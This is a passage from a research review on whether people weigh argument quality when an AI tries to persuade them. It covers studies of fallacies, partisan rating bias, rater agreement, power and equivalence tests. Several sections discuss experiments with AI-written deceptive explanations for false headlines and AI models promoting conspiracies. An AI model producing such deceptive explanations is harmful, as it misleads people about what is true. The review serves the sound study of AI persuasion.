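| False | Wrong | 2.58 | 2.35 | −0.23 |
| False | Right | 1.66 | 1.78 | 0.12 |
| True | Wrong | 2.48 | 2.46 | −0.02 |
| True | Right | 3.70 | 3.72 | 0.02 |

The main result is a coefficient of −0.35 (p = .02) for false headlines, which is the first difference in the table minus the second (−0.23 − 0.12). People believed a false headline 0.92 points more after a wrong verdict than after a right one when the explanations were valid, but only 0.57 points more when they were invalid. Invalid reasoning therefore reduced the AI's influence by more than a third. Invalid reasoning made no difference for true headlines, and Danry and colleagues found no significant effect for trivia.

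The version published in 2025, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, goes further and says that invalid explanations of false headlines did not affect people. They did have an effect, of 0.57, but a wrong verdict without any explanation had an effect of 0.71, so the invalid explanations seem to have added nothing to the verdict. People who respond to reasons would behave this way, giving some weight to the AI's opinion but none to a reason that doesn't support it.

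The experiment's valid and invalid explanations argued for different positions, because each headline had only one explanation for the wrong verdict. Among the false headlines, four had valid explanations and seven had invalid ones. One of the four reported that Elon Musk had offered to buy and delete Facebook. The seven included reports that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay and that Michelle Obama was divorcing her husband because he had admitted to being gay. Readers would probably have found these harder to believe whatever the explanation. The regression compares final beliefs, not changes in belief, so an apparent effect of bad logic could be due to this initial disbelief.

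Another problem is that the analysis must have included people who saw no explanation. Danry and colleagues say that they limited it to people who saw explanations, who gave 6,000 ratings, but their table lists 11,780, the total for everyone who judged headlines. In a separate regression on people who did see explanations, the average effect of a wrong verdict on false headlines was 1.03, which cannot be an average of 0.92 and 0.57. People who saw no explanation could not have reacted to its logic. If they showed no difference between the two sets of headlines, the real effect of validity is larger than the reported one, but if they showed the same difference as the one reported, it was caused by the headlines and not by validity.

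Finally, some of the "valid" explanations were hardly arguments. The AI wrote that a headline about Newsmax's expansion plans was false because Newsmax wasn't planning to expand, which is valid only because it restates the verdict. Several invalid explanations were irrelevant. In one, the AI tried to prove that Biden's officials had begged Trump for nuclear codes by citing the Trump campaign's remark that Biden was running from his record. The comparison may therefore show that people prefer a bare assertion to an irrelevant remark.

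In a further analysis, Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the public was to think that an explanation supported the verdict. Moving from 0 to 1 on this scale was associated with 1.26 points more belief in a false headline. This is a correlation across a few headlines, but it suggests that people cared whether the explanation seemed relevant. The study gives some reason to think that bad logic reduces belief change, but the evidence would be much stronger if each headline had both a valid and an invalid explanation.

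### Whether a fallacy is always a bad argument

These studies assume that an argument is bad if it belongs to a type on a list of fallacies. Hahn and Oaksford dispute this in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006). They found that slippery slopes, circular arguments and arguments from ignorance (concluding that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true) each have the same structure as arguments that most people accept. They concluded that the textbook examples are weak because of their content, not their form. Their later paper, *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), uses Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence to develop a theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content.

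Appeals to authority are a good example. Suppose a reader thinks that a claim is 50% likely to be true. She also thinks that an expert would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. When she learns that the expert endorses it, its probability should rise to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the speaker is equally likely to endorse the claim whether it is true or false, the probability should stay at 50%. This argument is worthless, even though it has the same form as the strong one.

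Nahar and colleagues used a definition of this fallacy that covers relying on a "valid authority or expert" without other evidence. Their example is someone who accepts evolution because the biologist Richard Dawkins says it is true. The evidence for evolution is a better reason than Dawkins's word, but a person who can't assess that evidence is right to give his word some weight. A participant who rated such a comment as fairly logical would have counted as missing a fallacy. Some of the participants' apparent insensitivity to argument quality may therefore be good judgement.

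Danry and colleagues' scoring has the same problem. According to one false headline, Pfizer had confirmed that vaccinated people can shed harmful proteins. The honest explanation was that a Pfizer spokesman and the US drug regulator knew of no such case. The researchers scored this explanation as invalid. It doesn't strictly prove the headline false, but it is a good reason to disbelieve it, because Pfizer's spokesman would hardly have said this if the company had confirmed the danger.

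A slippery slope argument can be strong too, if each step is likely enough. If a chain has four steps and each is 90% likely once the one before it has happened, the final outcome is 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% likely. If each step is only 30% likely, the outcome is less than 1% likely. In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) found that people were more likely to put the start and end of a slope in the same category when the two were more similar. This is one reason the steps are sometimes likely, since people who accept one case may well accept a similar one if they come to see it as the same kind of thing.

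Van Eemeren and colleagues partly agree. They regard a slippery slope as a misuse of a legitimate kind of argument because the predicted consequences are unlikely. But they hold that some types of argument, including the appeal to the majority, are always inappropriate. On a Bayesian view, widespread agreement can be evidence, for instance when most people on a street say that a shop has closed. The dispute is still open. In *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*, Stancu (2026) finds little agreement on what to evaluate in a slippery slope argument and proposes combining the two approaches.

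This weakens the case for using fallacies to test reason-responsiveness. A reader can see from the text that an argument is a slippery slope, but she needs outside knowledge to judge whether the steps are likely, just as she does to check a fact. Annotators also often disagree about fallacies. An experimenter can avoid much of the difficulty by weakening one piece of an argument's support instead of choosing arguments by fallacy type. For example, two neighbours are worse evidence about a town than 800 randomly chosen residents on either theory, and the reader can see this from the text.

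## Rating arguments on contested moral and political issues

Most people can judge a survey about a bus route fairly because they don't care what the result is. They often care a great deal about abortion or immigration, and may call an argument on those issues strong because they like its conclusion. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, measured how much people's ratings depend on their own views when the arguments concern the political issues they care about most.

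### Arguments written for each participant

In five experiments published in the *American Political Science Review*, participants named an issue they cared deeply about and gave their position on it. GPT-3 summarised each position in a sentence and wrote arguments for and against it. A supporter of universal healthcare might read that it is unfair to make people choose between basic needs and medical care, or that equal access would lengthen waiting times.

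The second experiment also asked participants to choose an issue on which they had no strong opinion. About 1,100 people then rated four arguments for their position and four against it on each issue. They rated strength from 1 to 7 and factual accuracy from 1 to 4. The table shows how much higher they rated the arguments on their own side.

| Issue | Strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The one they cared about most | 2.69 | 1.22 |
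| One on which they had no strong opinion | 0.46 | 0.18 |

On the issue participants cared about, the gap was about 45% of the strength scale and 41% of the accuracy scale, so asking about accuracy instead of strength did little to keep people's own views out of the ratings. Before reading, half of the participants were told to ignore their feelings and focus on the truth of each statement. This instruction raised strength ratings by only 0.27 points, so asking people to be fair probably doesn't remove much of the gap.

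Some of the gap may reflect good judgement, because the supporting and opposing arguments were different. When one participant wrote that Congress should address healthcare costs, GPT-3 objected that no single solution fits everyone, a weak objection whatever one's politics. But its objections do not seem to have been especially poor overall. When Velez and Liu had other people compare GPT-3's arguments with human ones from a debating website, its objections did as well as the human ones, while its supporting arguments did worse.

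An older experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) avoids this difficulty. Students read about two studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the designs between the two findings for different students, but students still thought the study that agreed with them was better designed.

An argument can affect people even if they rate it low. In Velez and Liu's third experiment, a civil, paragraph-long rebuttal reduced people's agreement with their own position by 0.51 points on a 7-point scale. The fourth and fifth experiments used hostile rebuttals, such as one that told a supporter of free public universities to stop expecting handouts. These made people about 0.2 points more extreme on a 7-point scale of the sacrifices they would make for their position. A civil rebuttal in the fifth experiment made them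 0.22 points less willing to defend it. These results are another reason to match strong and weak versions in tone, since a rude weak version could push readers away from its conclusion and inflate the measured effect of argument quality.

The participants were members of the public, but experts have opinions too. A philosopher who has written about abortion for twenty years knows the arguments well and has probably reached a conclusion. If she sorts arguments into strong and weak, her labels may partly reflect which conclusions she accepts.

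### What raters should be judging

The choice of raters matters less if they have a clear standard to apply, but philosophers disagree about what that standard should be. Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, defends an epistemic standard: an argument is good to the extent that its premises justify believing its conclusion. By this standard, the audience's reaction is irrelevant, since people often accept bad arguments and reject good ones. Siegel applies the standard to ethics as well. If an action would cause unnecessary suffering, that is a reason to think it wrong, and we can ask how good a reason it is.

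Others judge arguments in relation to the people who exchange them. Van Eemeren, who studied how pupils judge fallacies, judges an argument by whether it helps the parties resolve their disagreement under reasonable rules they accept. He thinks it is usually better, on moral and policy questions, to look for what all the parties can accept than for objective truth. Siegel objects that people who share an unjustified belief could follow every rule and agree on something they have no good reason to believe. Van Eemeren replies that their starting points must also have passed critical tests, but Siegel thinks passing those tests again depends only on what the parties accept.

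Christopher Tindale goes further in *The Anthropology of Argument* (2021). He argues that cultures differ in what they count as a reason, and that Western theorists have wrongly dismissed the evidence some cultures find in dreams, rituals and landscapes. Siegel welcomes the study of these practices but thinks Tindale often blurs the difference between justifying a claim and persuading someone of it.

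An experiment on reason-responsiveness needs something like Siegel's epistemic standard to avoid the circularity of the student-exam experiments. But an argument's strength still depends on its audience, since an argument from scripture may give a believer a reason to oppose abortion and give an atheist almost none. The standard can allow for this because what a premise justifies depends on what else a person has good reason to believe. Researchers can therefore choose premises that their participants have reason to accept, then judge how well those premises support the conclusion without asking whether anyone was convinced. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, makes this standard numerical by using Bayes' rule to calculate how far an argument should change someone's belief.

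A third view comes from researchers who build software to assess arguments. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, hold the *perspectivist* view that an argument can have several valid ratings, because raters differ in their values and experience, and that averaging the ratings loses information. They reviewed 103 datasets of rated arguments and found that only 24 provided each person's ratings. Five gave the raters' stance on the issue, and three excluded raters who disagreed with the others. For most of these datasets, nobody can check whether the ratings depended on the raters' side of the issue.

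Keeping individual ratings takes little effort and lets researchers compare results across groups of raters. Some disagreement is just error, as Romberg and colleagues acknowledge, and a misreading of an argument shouldn't count as another perspective on it. But where raters do hold different standards, researchers can calculate the effect of argument quality on persuasion separately with ratings from people on the left and people on the right. If better arguments persuade more in both cases, the conclusion doesn't depend on whose standard is correct.

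Researchers must also avoid accidentally asking raters about persuasiveness. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) presents a widely used scheme that divides argument quality into three parts. *Cogency* means the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. *Effectiveness* is the power to persuade, and *reasonableness* is how well the argument helps to resolve the wider dispute. Only cogency suits this test. A rating of overall quality includes effectiveness, which would make the test circular again.

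### Keeping the conclusion out of the ratings

A strong argument for admitting fewer immigrants might cite a finding that low-paid workers' wages fell in 40 towns with high immigration but not in 40 similar towns with less immigration, and add that the state should protect these workers' wages. The weak version might cite a fall in wages in only one town, where the largest factory closed in the same year and could have caused the fall.

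Raters can suppose that the premises are true and judge only how well those premises support the conclusion. Someone who favours immigration can then admit that evidence from 40 towns is stronger than evidence from one, without conceding that wages fell. The researcher can check that raters do this by including arguments of the same form about an uncontroversial topic, such as fish stocks. If supporters of immigration give only the immigration argument a lower rating, they are still reacting to its conclusion.

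Raters who judge only whether the conclusion follows from the premises will give full marks to circular arguments, so they should also judge each premise separately. A fact-checker can settle whether wages fell, but not whether the state should put low-paid workers first. The simplest way to handle disagreement about a moral premise is to include the same one in both the strong and weak versions of the argument, so that the disagreement affects them equally. Averaging the premise ratings would be a mistake, because one false premise can ruin an argument however good the others are.

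*Balancing the panel* means recruiting equal numbers of raters from each side. Suppose they rate the two versions from 1 to 7 as follows:

| Raters | Strong version | Weak version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want less immigration | 6.4 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Want more immigration | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Balanced panel | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Both groups prefer the strong version, even though they disagree about how good it is. A one-sided panel would also rank these two messages correctly, because both argue for the same position and the raters' bias affects both. Comparing arguments for opposite positions is riskier. If the two sides are equally biased, people who want more immigration would give 5.4 to a weak argument for it and only 3.6 to the strong argument against it. A balanced panel would rank them correctly, at 3.5 and 5.0. Balance works less well if one side is more biased than the other,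 and it may be hard to achieve with experts if most of a profession leans the same way.

A stricter rule counts an argument as strong only if opponents rate it well. Their approval is informative because they are biased against the argument. But with a pass mark of 4, the strong version above would fail, and the arguments that passed would tend to have modest conclusions or avoid any moral premise that opponents reject. It is better to require that opponents rate the strong version clearly above the weak one, and to confirm this with a second group of opponents, since some arguments will pass the first time by luck.

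*Mirrored arguments* test for this bias directly. The researcher writes a second argument in which wages rose in the same 40 towns and the country should therefore admit more immigrants. If raters give one argument 6 and the other 3, something other than the quality of the evidence is affecting their ratings. That may be bias, or it may be prior knowledge, because someone who knows the earlier research can reasonably doubt a finding that contradicts it. Moral arguments are also hard to mirror. For example, an argument from a woman's right to control her own body has no counterpart that differs only in the direction of a result.

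Another approach is to identify clearly bad arguments instead of ranking good ones. Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023), in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments*, propose eight criteria that educated people should apply in the same way whatever their values. Their example is a 2006 report by the economist Nicholas Stern, which concluded that strong, early action on climate change is worth much more than it costs. An argument for this conclusion is incomplete unless it covers both what happens if governments act and what happens if they don't, and a rater can see if either is missing whatever she thinks of climate policy. Hoffmann and Catrambone would not call the argument bad for how heavily Stern weighted costs to future generations, since informed people can reasonably disagree about that.

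These criteria give experimenters a good way to write a weak version of an argument. An argument that immigrants cost the government more than they contribute has to include both government spending on immigrants and the taxes they pay. Deleting the tax figures makes the argument worse by a standard that both sides can accept. In Hoffmann and Catrambone's own tests, two coders showed good to very good agreement, but only after substantial training and under laboratory conditions. Meeting the criteria does not show that an argument is good.

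### How much experts agree

Researchers often report agreement as *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A negative value means that raters disagree more than chance would predict.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) provides a simple example. Two legal experts read 180 pairs of AI-written arguments, with both arguments in a pair taking the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They disagreed on 80 pairs. Two people choosing at random would disagree on about half, so alpha is roughly

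1 − (80/180) / (1/2) = 1 − 0.89 = 0.11.

The experts were predicting persuasion, which may be harder to agree on than cogency. But agreement on quality is also modest. When experts rated arguments using the scheme from Wachsmuth and colleagues, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality.

Disagreement matters because mistaken labels shrink the quality effect. Suppose that one argument in each pair really is better, and that each legal expert identifies it with probability *p*, making mistakes independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

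p² + (1 − p)² = 100/180

The solution is p = 2/3. Now suppose that better arguments change people's beliefs by 6 points more than worse ones, and that a researcher lets one of these experts decide which arguments are "strong". The labels are right for two-thirds of the pairs and reversed for the rest, so the measured effect is

(2/3 × 6) − (1/3 × 6) = 2.

The measured effect is two-thirds smaller than the true effect, although the audience responded to quality throughout. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 74% of the time and would raise the measured effect to 2.9 points.

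In this example, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of alpha (√0.11 ≈ 1/3). Roughly the same rule applies when one expert rates arguments on a scale and the researcher compares the highest-rated with the lowest-rated. With an alpha of 0.51 and a true effect of 6 points, the measured effect would be about 4.3 points.

These calculations assume that experts make different mistakes. If they all favour the same side, they can agree closely and still be wrong. Excluding raters who disagree with the majority, as was done for three of the datasets, raises alpha, but perhaps only by making the panel more uniform.

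Discussion might help raters to correct their mistakes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss them in pairs and then revise their scores. Some disagreements were about whether particular techniques would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of people outside their pair. Overall agreement was no better after discussion (49%) than before it (53%), and both figures are close to chance. But when researchers were highly confident, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. This improvement is uncertain because each of the last two figures is based on only about 70 comparisons, but it suggests recording raters' confidence and using only the confident judgements to sort arguments.

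### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of arguments for little money. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce a ranking based on the judgements of paid online workers. The models compared arguments two at a time, and the best ranking correlated with the human one at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the kind of correlation. On individual pairs, the best agreement was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa (a measure similar to alpha), about the same as agreement between people. This makes a model a reasonable substitute for one online worker, but the ranking came from ordinary people's impressions, so matching it doesn't establish that a model can recognise a cogent argument.

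Models may also rate arguments by different criteria than experts do. In the legal study, models acting as judges and both experts rated GPT-5.1's arguments the best. But the models consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, while neither expert ranked them last.

Models compare less favourably with experts in *TASTE*. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a 5-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. If the researchers' preferences were correct, a true quality effect of 6 points would appear as only (0.6 × 6) − (0.4 × 6) = 1.2 points when measured with a model that was right 60% of the time.

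With 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points. Judging a research proposal also differs from judging an argument about immigration, though both require weighing reasons without an answer key. The 77% applies only to clear cases, so it overstates how well the researchers would agree on an ordinary pair.

Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. A model's stated probability that one proposal was better than another changed by up to 25 percentage points when their order was reversed. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though in a test of only 18 pairs. Researchers who use models to rate arguments should therefore show each pair in both orders and leave out information the model doesn't need.

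Developers train models on human preferences, so a model may also rate arguments highly just because people find them convincing, which would make the test circular again. Asking the model a narrow question, such as whether an argument about the net cost of immigration includes tax revenue, reduces this risk compared with asking for an overall score.

Mirrored arguments are especially useful for testing a model's political bias. A human rater who sees both versions may notice that they mirror each other, but a model can rate each one in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other. Equal ratings would be evidence that the model doesn't favour either side, but not that it can judge quality, since a model that gave every argument a 4 would also rate both versions equally.

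## Designing a direct test and reading a small or null difference

Once raters have sorted arguments fairly, researchers can run the direct test, in which an AI gives either strong or weak reasons for the same position. Hardly anyone has run this test. The closest experiments gave people good or poor explanations for an AI's verdict, put an AI label on arguments that people had written, or removed the reasons altogether.

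### The nearest experiments

Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 Americans to rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated AI fact-checker then gave a verdict on each claim, and people could revise their ratings. Some people saw only the verdict. Others also saw a poor explanation, which was vague, supported a different conclusion, or was irrelevant, such as a remark about cats when the claim was about humans. The rest saw a plausible explanation by ChatGPT. Averaging the published results over the ten claims gives these figures:

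| What people saw | Moved towards the verdict | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 58% | 2.68 |
| Verdict and poor explanation | 60% | 2.75 |
| Verdict and plausible explanation | 69% | 4.65 |

The effect of explanation quality is about 1.9 points on this 20-point range. Plausible explanations moved people about 70% further than poor ones did, although, as Sergeeva and colleagues emphasise, getting any advice mattered more than how good the explanation was. Poor explanations added almost nothing to the effect of the verdict alone, as we would expect if people had ignored them.

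The explanations also differed in more than their reasoning. The poor ones imitated a badly trained model, so they may have been less fluent as well as less logical. Responding to plausibility did not make people more accurate. The AI's verdict was wrong for five claims, and most people had initially been right about three of these. The majority was wrong about all three after plausible explanations, one after poor explanations, and none after bare verdicts.

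*Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, by Karabelnicoff and Madsen, comes closest to the classic design. They analysed responses from 232 office workers, who read emails in which one employee advised another. Strong emails cited evidence such as statistics, while weak ones relied on personal opinion. The sender was either reliable or unreliable, and half the participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the sign-off. Before and after reading, participants estimated how likely the recipient was to follow the advice, on a scale from 0 to 100.

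Strong arguments raised this estimate by 18.7 points more than weak ones did. The ChatGPT label lowered the estimate by about 7 points but did not significantly change the gap between strong and weak arguments. Judging by the test statistics, though, the label could have changed that gap by as much as 7 points, so the experiment does not show that people weigh arguments equally carefully when an AI is involved. Humans wrote all the emails, and participants predicted someone else's decision instead of reporting their own beliefs. Each participant also read both strong and weak emails, which probably made the contrast easier to notice.

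Other work on labels suggests the same. Teigen, Madsen and George (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, found that people rated statistical arguments as more persuasive than stories, but that the type of argument did not change the effect of an AI label. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that in studies by Ji and Zhang, an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, and strong arguments partly offset this.

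In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report a larger experiment that compared advice with and without reasons. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. People first read advice for or against pushing him, which either included several sentences of argument or contained only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table shows how many people then judged it right to push.

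| Adviser | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The advice had a very large effect, and the argument added little or nothing to it. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the argument widened the gap by 3 points at most. Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had seen an argument rated the advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.49 out of 6). Researchers who had measured only plausibility might have concluded that the arguments were persuading people.

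Krügel and colleagues suggest that people took the advice because it offered an easy way out of a dilemma. Or the arguments may have been too familiar to add anything. Anyone can work out that five deaths are worse than one, so a bare recommendation may be enough to bring the argument to mind. Jones and colleagues found the opposite pattern with questions about physics and probability, where conversations with an AI persuaded people much more than just stating the answer. Something in the conversations other than the reasons could have contributed, but most people can't reconstruct a physics argument from its conclusion. Reasons may therefore matter more when readers can't supply them themselves.

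### Building the test

The researcher starts with positions on which most people have no firm view. For this reason, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) used policies on geoengineering, imported drugs, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. About ten positions would be better than one, because a single pair of messages might happen to differ in something besides quality.

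Suppose one position is that secondary schools should start an hour later. The researcher has an AI write a strong case and then asks it to change only the sentences that give the evidence:

- Strong: "An education authority chose 40 of its 80 schools by lot to start an hour later. Absence fell by a fifth in those schools. It did not change in the other 40."
- Weak: "An education authority let 40 of its 80 schools volunteer to start an hour later. Absence fell by a fifth in those schools. Nobody recorded absence in the other 40."

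Both versions promise the same benefit, make the same number of claims and sound equally confident. Readers can see the weak version's flaws in the text. Schools that volunteer may already be improving, and without figures from other schools, nobody can tell whether absence fell everywhere.

The researcher should then compare the versions' length, reading difficulty and use of hedges such as "perhaps". Liu and colleagues found that AI messages were longer and more complex than human ones and expressed more conviction. A model's strong and weak versions may differ in the same ways. If the weak version is shorter, she shouldn't lengthen it by adding minor points, because that would change the number of arguments. She also shouldn't pad a short strong version, because Obermaier and Koch found that clearly weak additions can make a strong argument less persuasive.

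Raters who don't know the purpose of the study then judge how well the evidence in each version supports the conclusion. The researcher decides in advance how far apart the ratings must be. Karabelnicoff and Madsen, for example, accepted an argument as strong only if its average pilot rating was above 70 out of 100, and as weak only if it was below 30.

She next assigns participants at random to one of four groups. The results might look like this, on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100:

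| Group | Average agreement afterwards |
|---|---|
| No message | 50 |
| Bare position ("An AI argues that schools should start later") | 53 |
| Weak arguments | 55 |
| Strong arguments | 59 |

The quality effect is 59 − 55 = 4 points. Comparison with the group that reads only the position splits the other 5 points into 3 from the AI's endorsement and 2 from the weak message. Sergeeva and colleagues recommend such a baseline for all research on AI advice, because verdicts alone had a large effect in their experiment. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gives another reason to include one. People estimated whether someone in a photograph was over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation without any explanation. In 98.1% of 60,252 cases, they either moved towards the recommendation or stayed where they were.

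The researcher could also tell all participants that she chose which side the AI would argue for, so they have no reason to give its endorsement any weight.

An optional fifth group would read a statement that has the form of a reason but no content, such as "Schools should start later because a later start would be better for schools." Psychologists call such explanations *placebic*. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites research by Langer and colleagues suggesting that people notice when an explanation is missing but may accept an empty one if little is at stake. If the fifth group changes its views as much as the group that reads weak arguments, the appearance of reasoning may be enough to produce the weak arguments' effect.

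The researcher should give half of the readers a motive to think about the arguments, for example by telling them that they will have to explain their view to another participant. The other half could read the text during a distracting task. In *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, an experiment on shower foam advertising, people rated features more favourably when strong arguments supported them. The difference was 2.6 points when the researchers had encouraged a concern for accuracy and 1.9 points when they had encouraged a concern for connection with others.

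The test should measure the quality effect in each half, not only overall persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that interaction with an AI, which should have made people think more, did not persuade them demonstrably more than a single generic message. Thinking may still have made a difference, because more thought should make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, and the two changes can cancel out.

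Finally, before and after reading, participants report their own beliefs about both the policy and its claimed effect on absence, as in the speed-limit example.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researcher wants to detect and how much individual answers vary. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size, a standard deviation σ and a true difference δ, the number in each group is approximately

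n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a 2-point quality effect when the standard deviation is 15, she needs 15.7 × 225/4 ≈ 880 people per group. If the standard deviation is 25, she needs 15.7 × 625/4 ≈ 2,450 per group.

Measuring belief beforehand can make the difference between these two figures. Much of the variation in final answers exists because people began with different opinions, and the researcher can adjust for that. If the correlation between people's answers before and after is 0.8, the adjustment reduces a standard deviation of 25 to

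25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 25 × 0.6 = 15.

Asking one extra question at the start therefore saves almost two-thirds of the participants.

Testing whether attention changes the quality effect takes many more people. Suppose the effect is 3 points among attentive readers and 1 point among distracted ones. The difference is again 2 points, but each effect is uncertain. With a standard deviation of 15, the researcher needs about 1,770 people in each of four groups, or roughly 7,000 in total, compared with 1,760 for the simple comparison of strong and weak arguments. A study just large enough to find a quality effect will usually be too small to show that the effect depends on attention.

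### How small is small

A 2-point difference is small, but so are most differences between messages. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two ways of writing a message, such as with or without humour. The median effect was a correlation of about 0.10 between the version people read and how far it persuaded them. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale, that correlation is a difference of about 5 points, while a 2-point difference is a correlation of only 0.04.

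Argument strength did better than most choices, with an average correlation of 0.19, or nearly 10 points on the same scale. O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall. For argument strength, it ran from −0.08 to 0.44, or roughly −4 to 24 points. A single experiment could therefore find no effect and still be consistent with the earlier studies, even though strong arguments persuade more on average. Only two of the 30 choices had a prediction interval entirely above zero, and one of those was including more evidence, with an average correlation of 0.23.

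These figures describe how much two messages differ in their effect, and O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that they don't measure how persuasive either message is. If strong arguments raise agreement by 20 points and weak ones raise it by 19, the quality effect is small even though both messages work very well.

It therefore helps to compare the quality effect with the message's total effect. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI messages changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, so a 2-point quality effect would be at least half of the total. In the 2026 conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the AI moved people 12.9 points, so a 2-point quality effect would be less than a sixth of the total.

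Another useful benchmark is how far careful judges think each version's evidence should move an undecided person. Karabelnicoff and Madsen did something similar with a formula based on Bayes' rule, which accounted for about 86% of the variation between people's final estimates. But they took the strength of each argument from ordinary people's ratings in the pilot study. The close fit therefore shows that people respond to strength as others perceive it. Showing that they respond by the right amount would require expert judgements.

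O'Keefe's reviews of good argumentative practice provide a benchmark that does not depend on pretested argument strength. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) combines them to examine whether arguing responsibly makes persuaders less persuasive. A positive correlation means the practice made messages more persuasive.

| Practice | Studies | Average correlation |
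|---|---|---|
| Stating the conclusion instead of leaving it implicit | 17 | 0.10 |
| Making the conclusion specific | 18 | 0.10 |
| Naming the sources of information | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument | 18 | 0.14 |
| Refuting objections instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Mentioning objections without refuting them | 65 | −0.05 |

Messages that state their conclusion, name their sources and answer objections are usually slightly more persuasive. These correlations suggest that improving one aspect of an argument will typically add a few points. But they mostly reflect how open and complete a message is, not how well its evidence supports its conclusion, because a message can have all these features and still rely on a worthless study.

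### Showing that an effect is negligible

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that argument quality makes no difference. To show that any effect is too small to matter, the researcher must first define the smallest effect that would matter, known as the *smallest effect of interest*. She should choose it before seeing the data, using benchmarks like those above.

Suppose she chooses 2 points. An *equivalence test* asks whether the data rule out both an effect of +2 or more and an effect of −2 or less. In practice, she calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies between −2 and 2. With 880 people per group and a standard deviation of 15, the interval extends about 1.2 points on either side of the result:

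- If the strong version does 0.5 points better, the interval is −0.7 to 1.7, and she can conclude that the effect is negligible by her standard.
- If it does 1.2 points better, the interval is 0.0 to 2.4. The usual significance test finds no effect, but an effect worth caring about remains possible, so the result is inconclusive.

With a very large sample, an effect can be both statistically significant and negligible. If each group had 10,000 people and the strong version did 0.8 points better, argument quality would almost certainly have an effect, but one smaller than 2 points.

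Showing equivalence takes slightly more people than showing a difference. If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 960 people per group for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test when the standard deviation is 15, or about 2,680 when it is 25.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, another version of their conspiracy study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) let readers decide how small a difference must be to count as unimportant. For each null result, they use the end of the 95% interval farther from zero as the equivalence bound. In their first study, the bound for the difference between promoting and debunking is about 4 points, so only a reader who considers a 4-point difference unimportant would count the two as equally persuasive.

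### Explaining a null result

Even an equivalence test shows only that these two versions had nearly the same effect on these readers. This could happen for several reasons, most of which don't imply that the AI bypassed anyone's reasoning.

A small or null difference may mean that the strong and weak versions hardly differed, as in the *Levers* comparison that used an instruction to fabricate. Similarly, frontier models may be about equally persuasive because their arguments are about equally good. Before the experiment begins, the blind ratings should show whether the versions are too similar. The researcher should also check the texts that participants actually saw, especially if the AI wrote a new one for each person.

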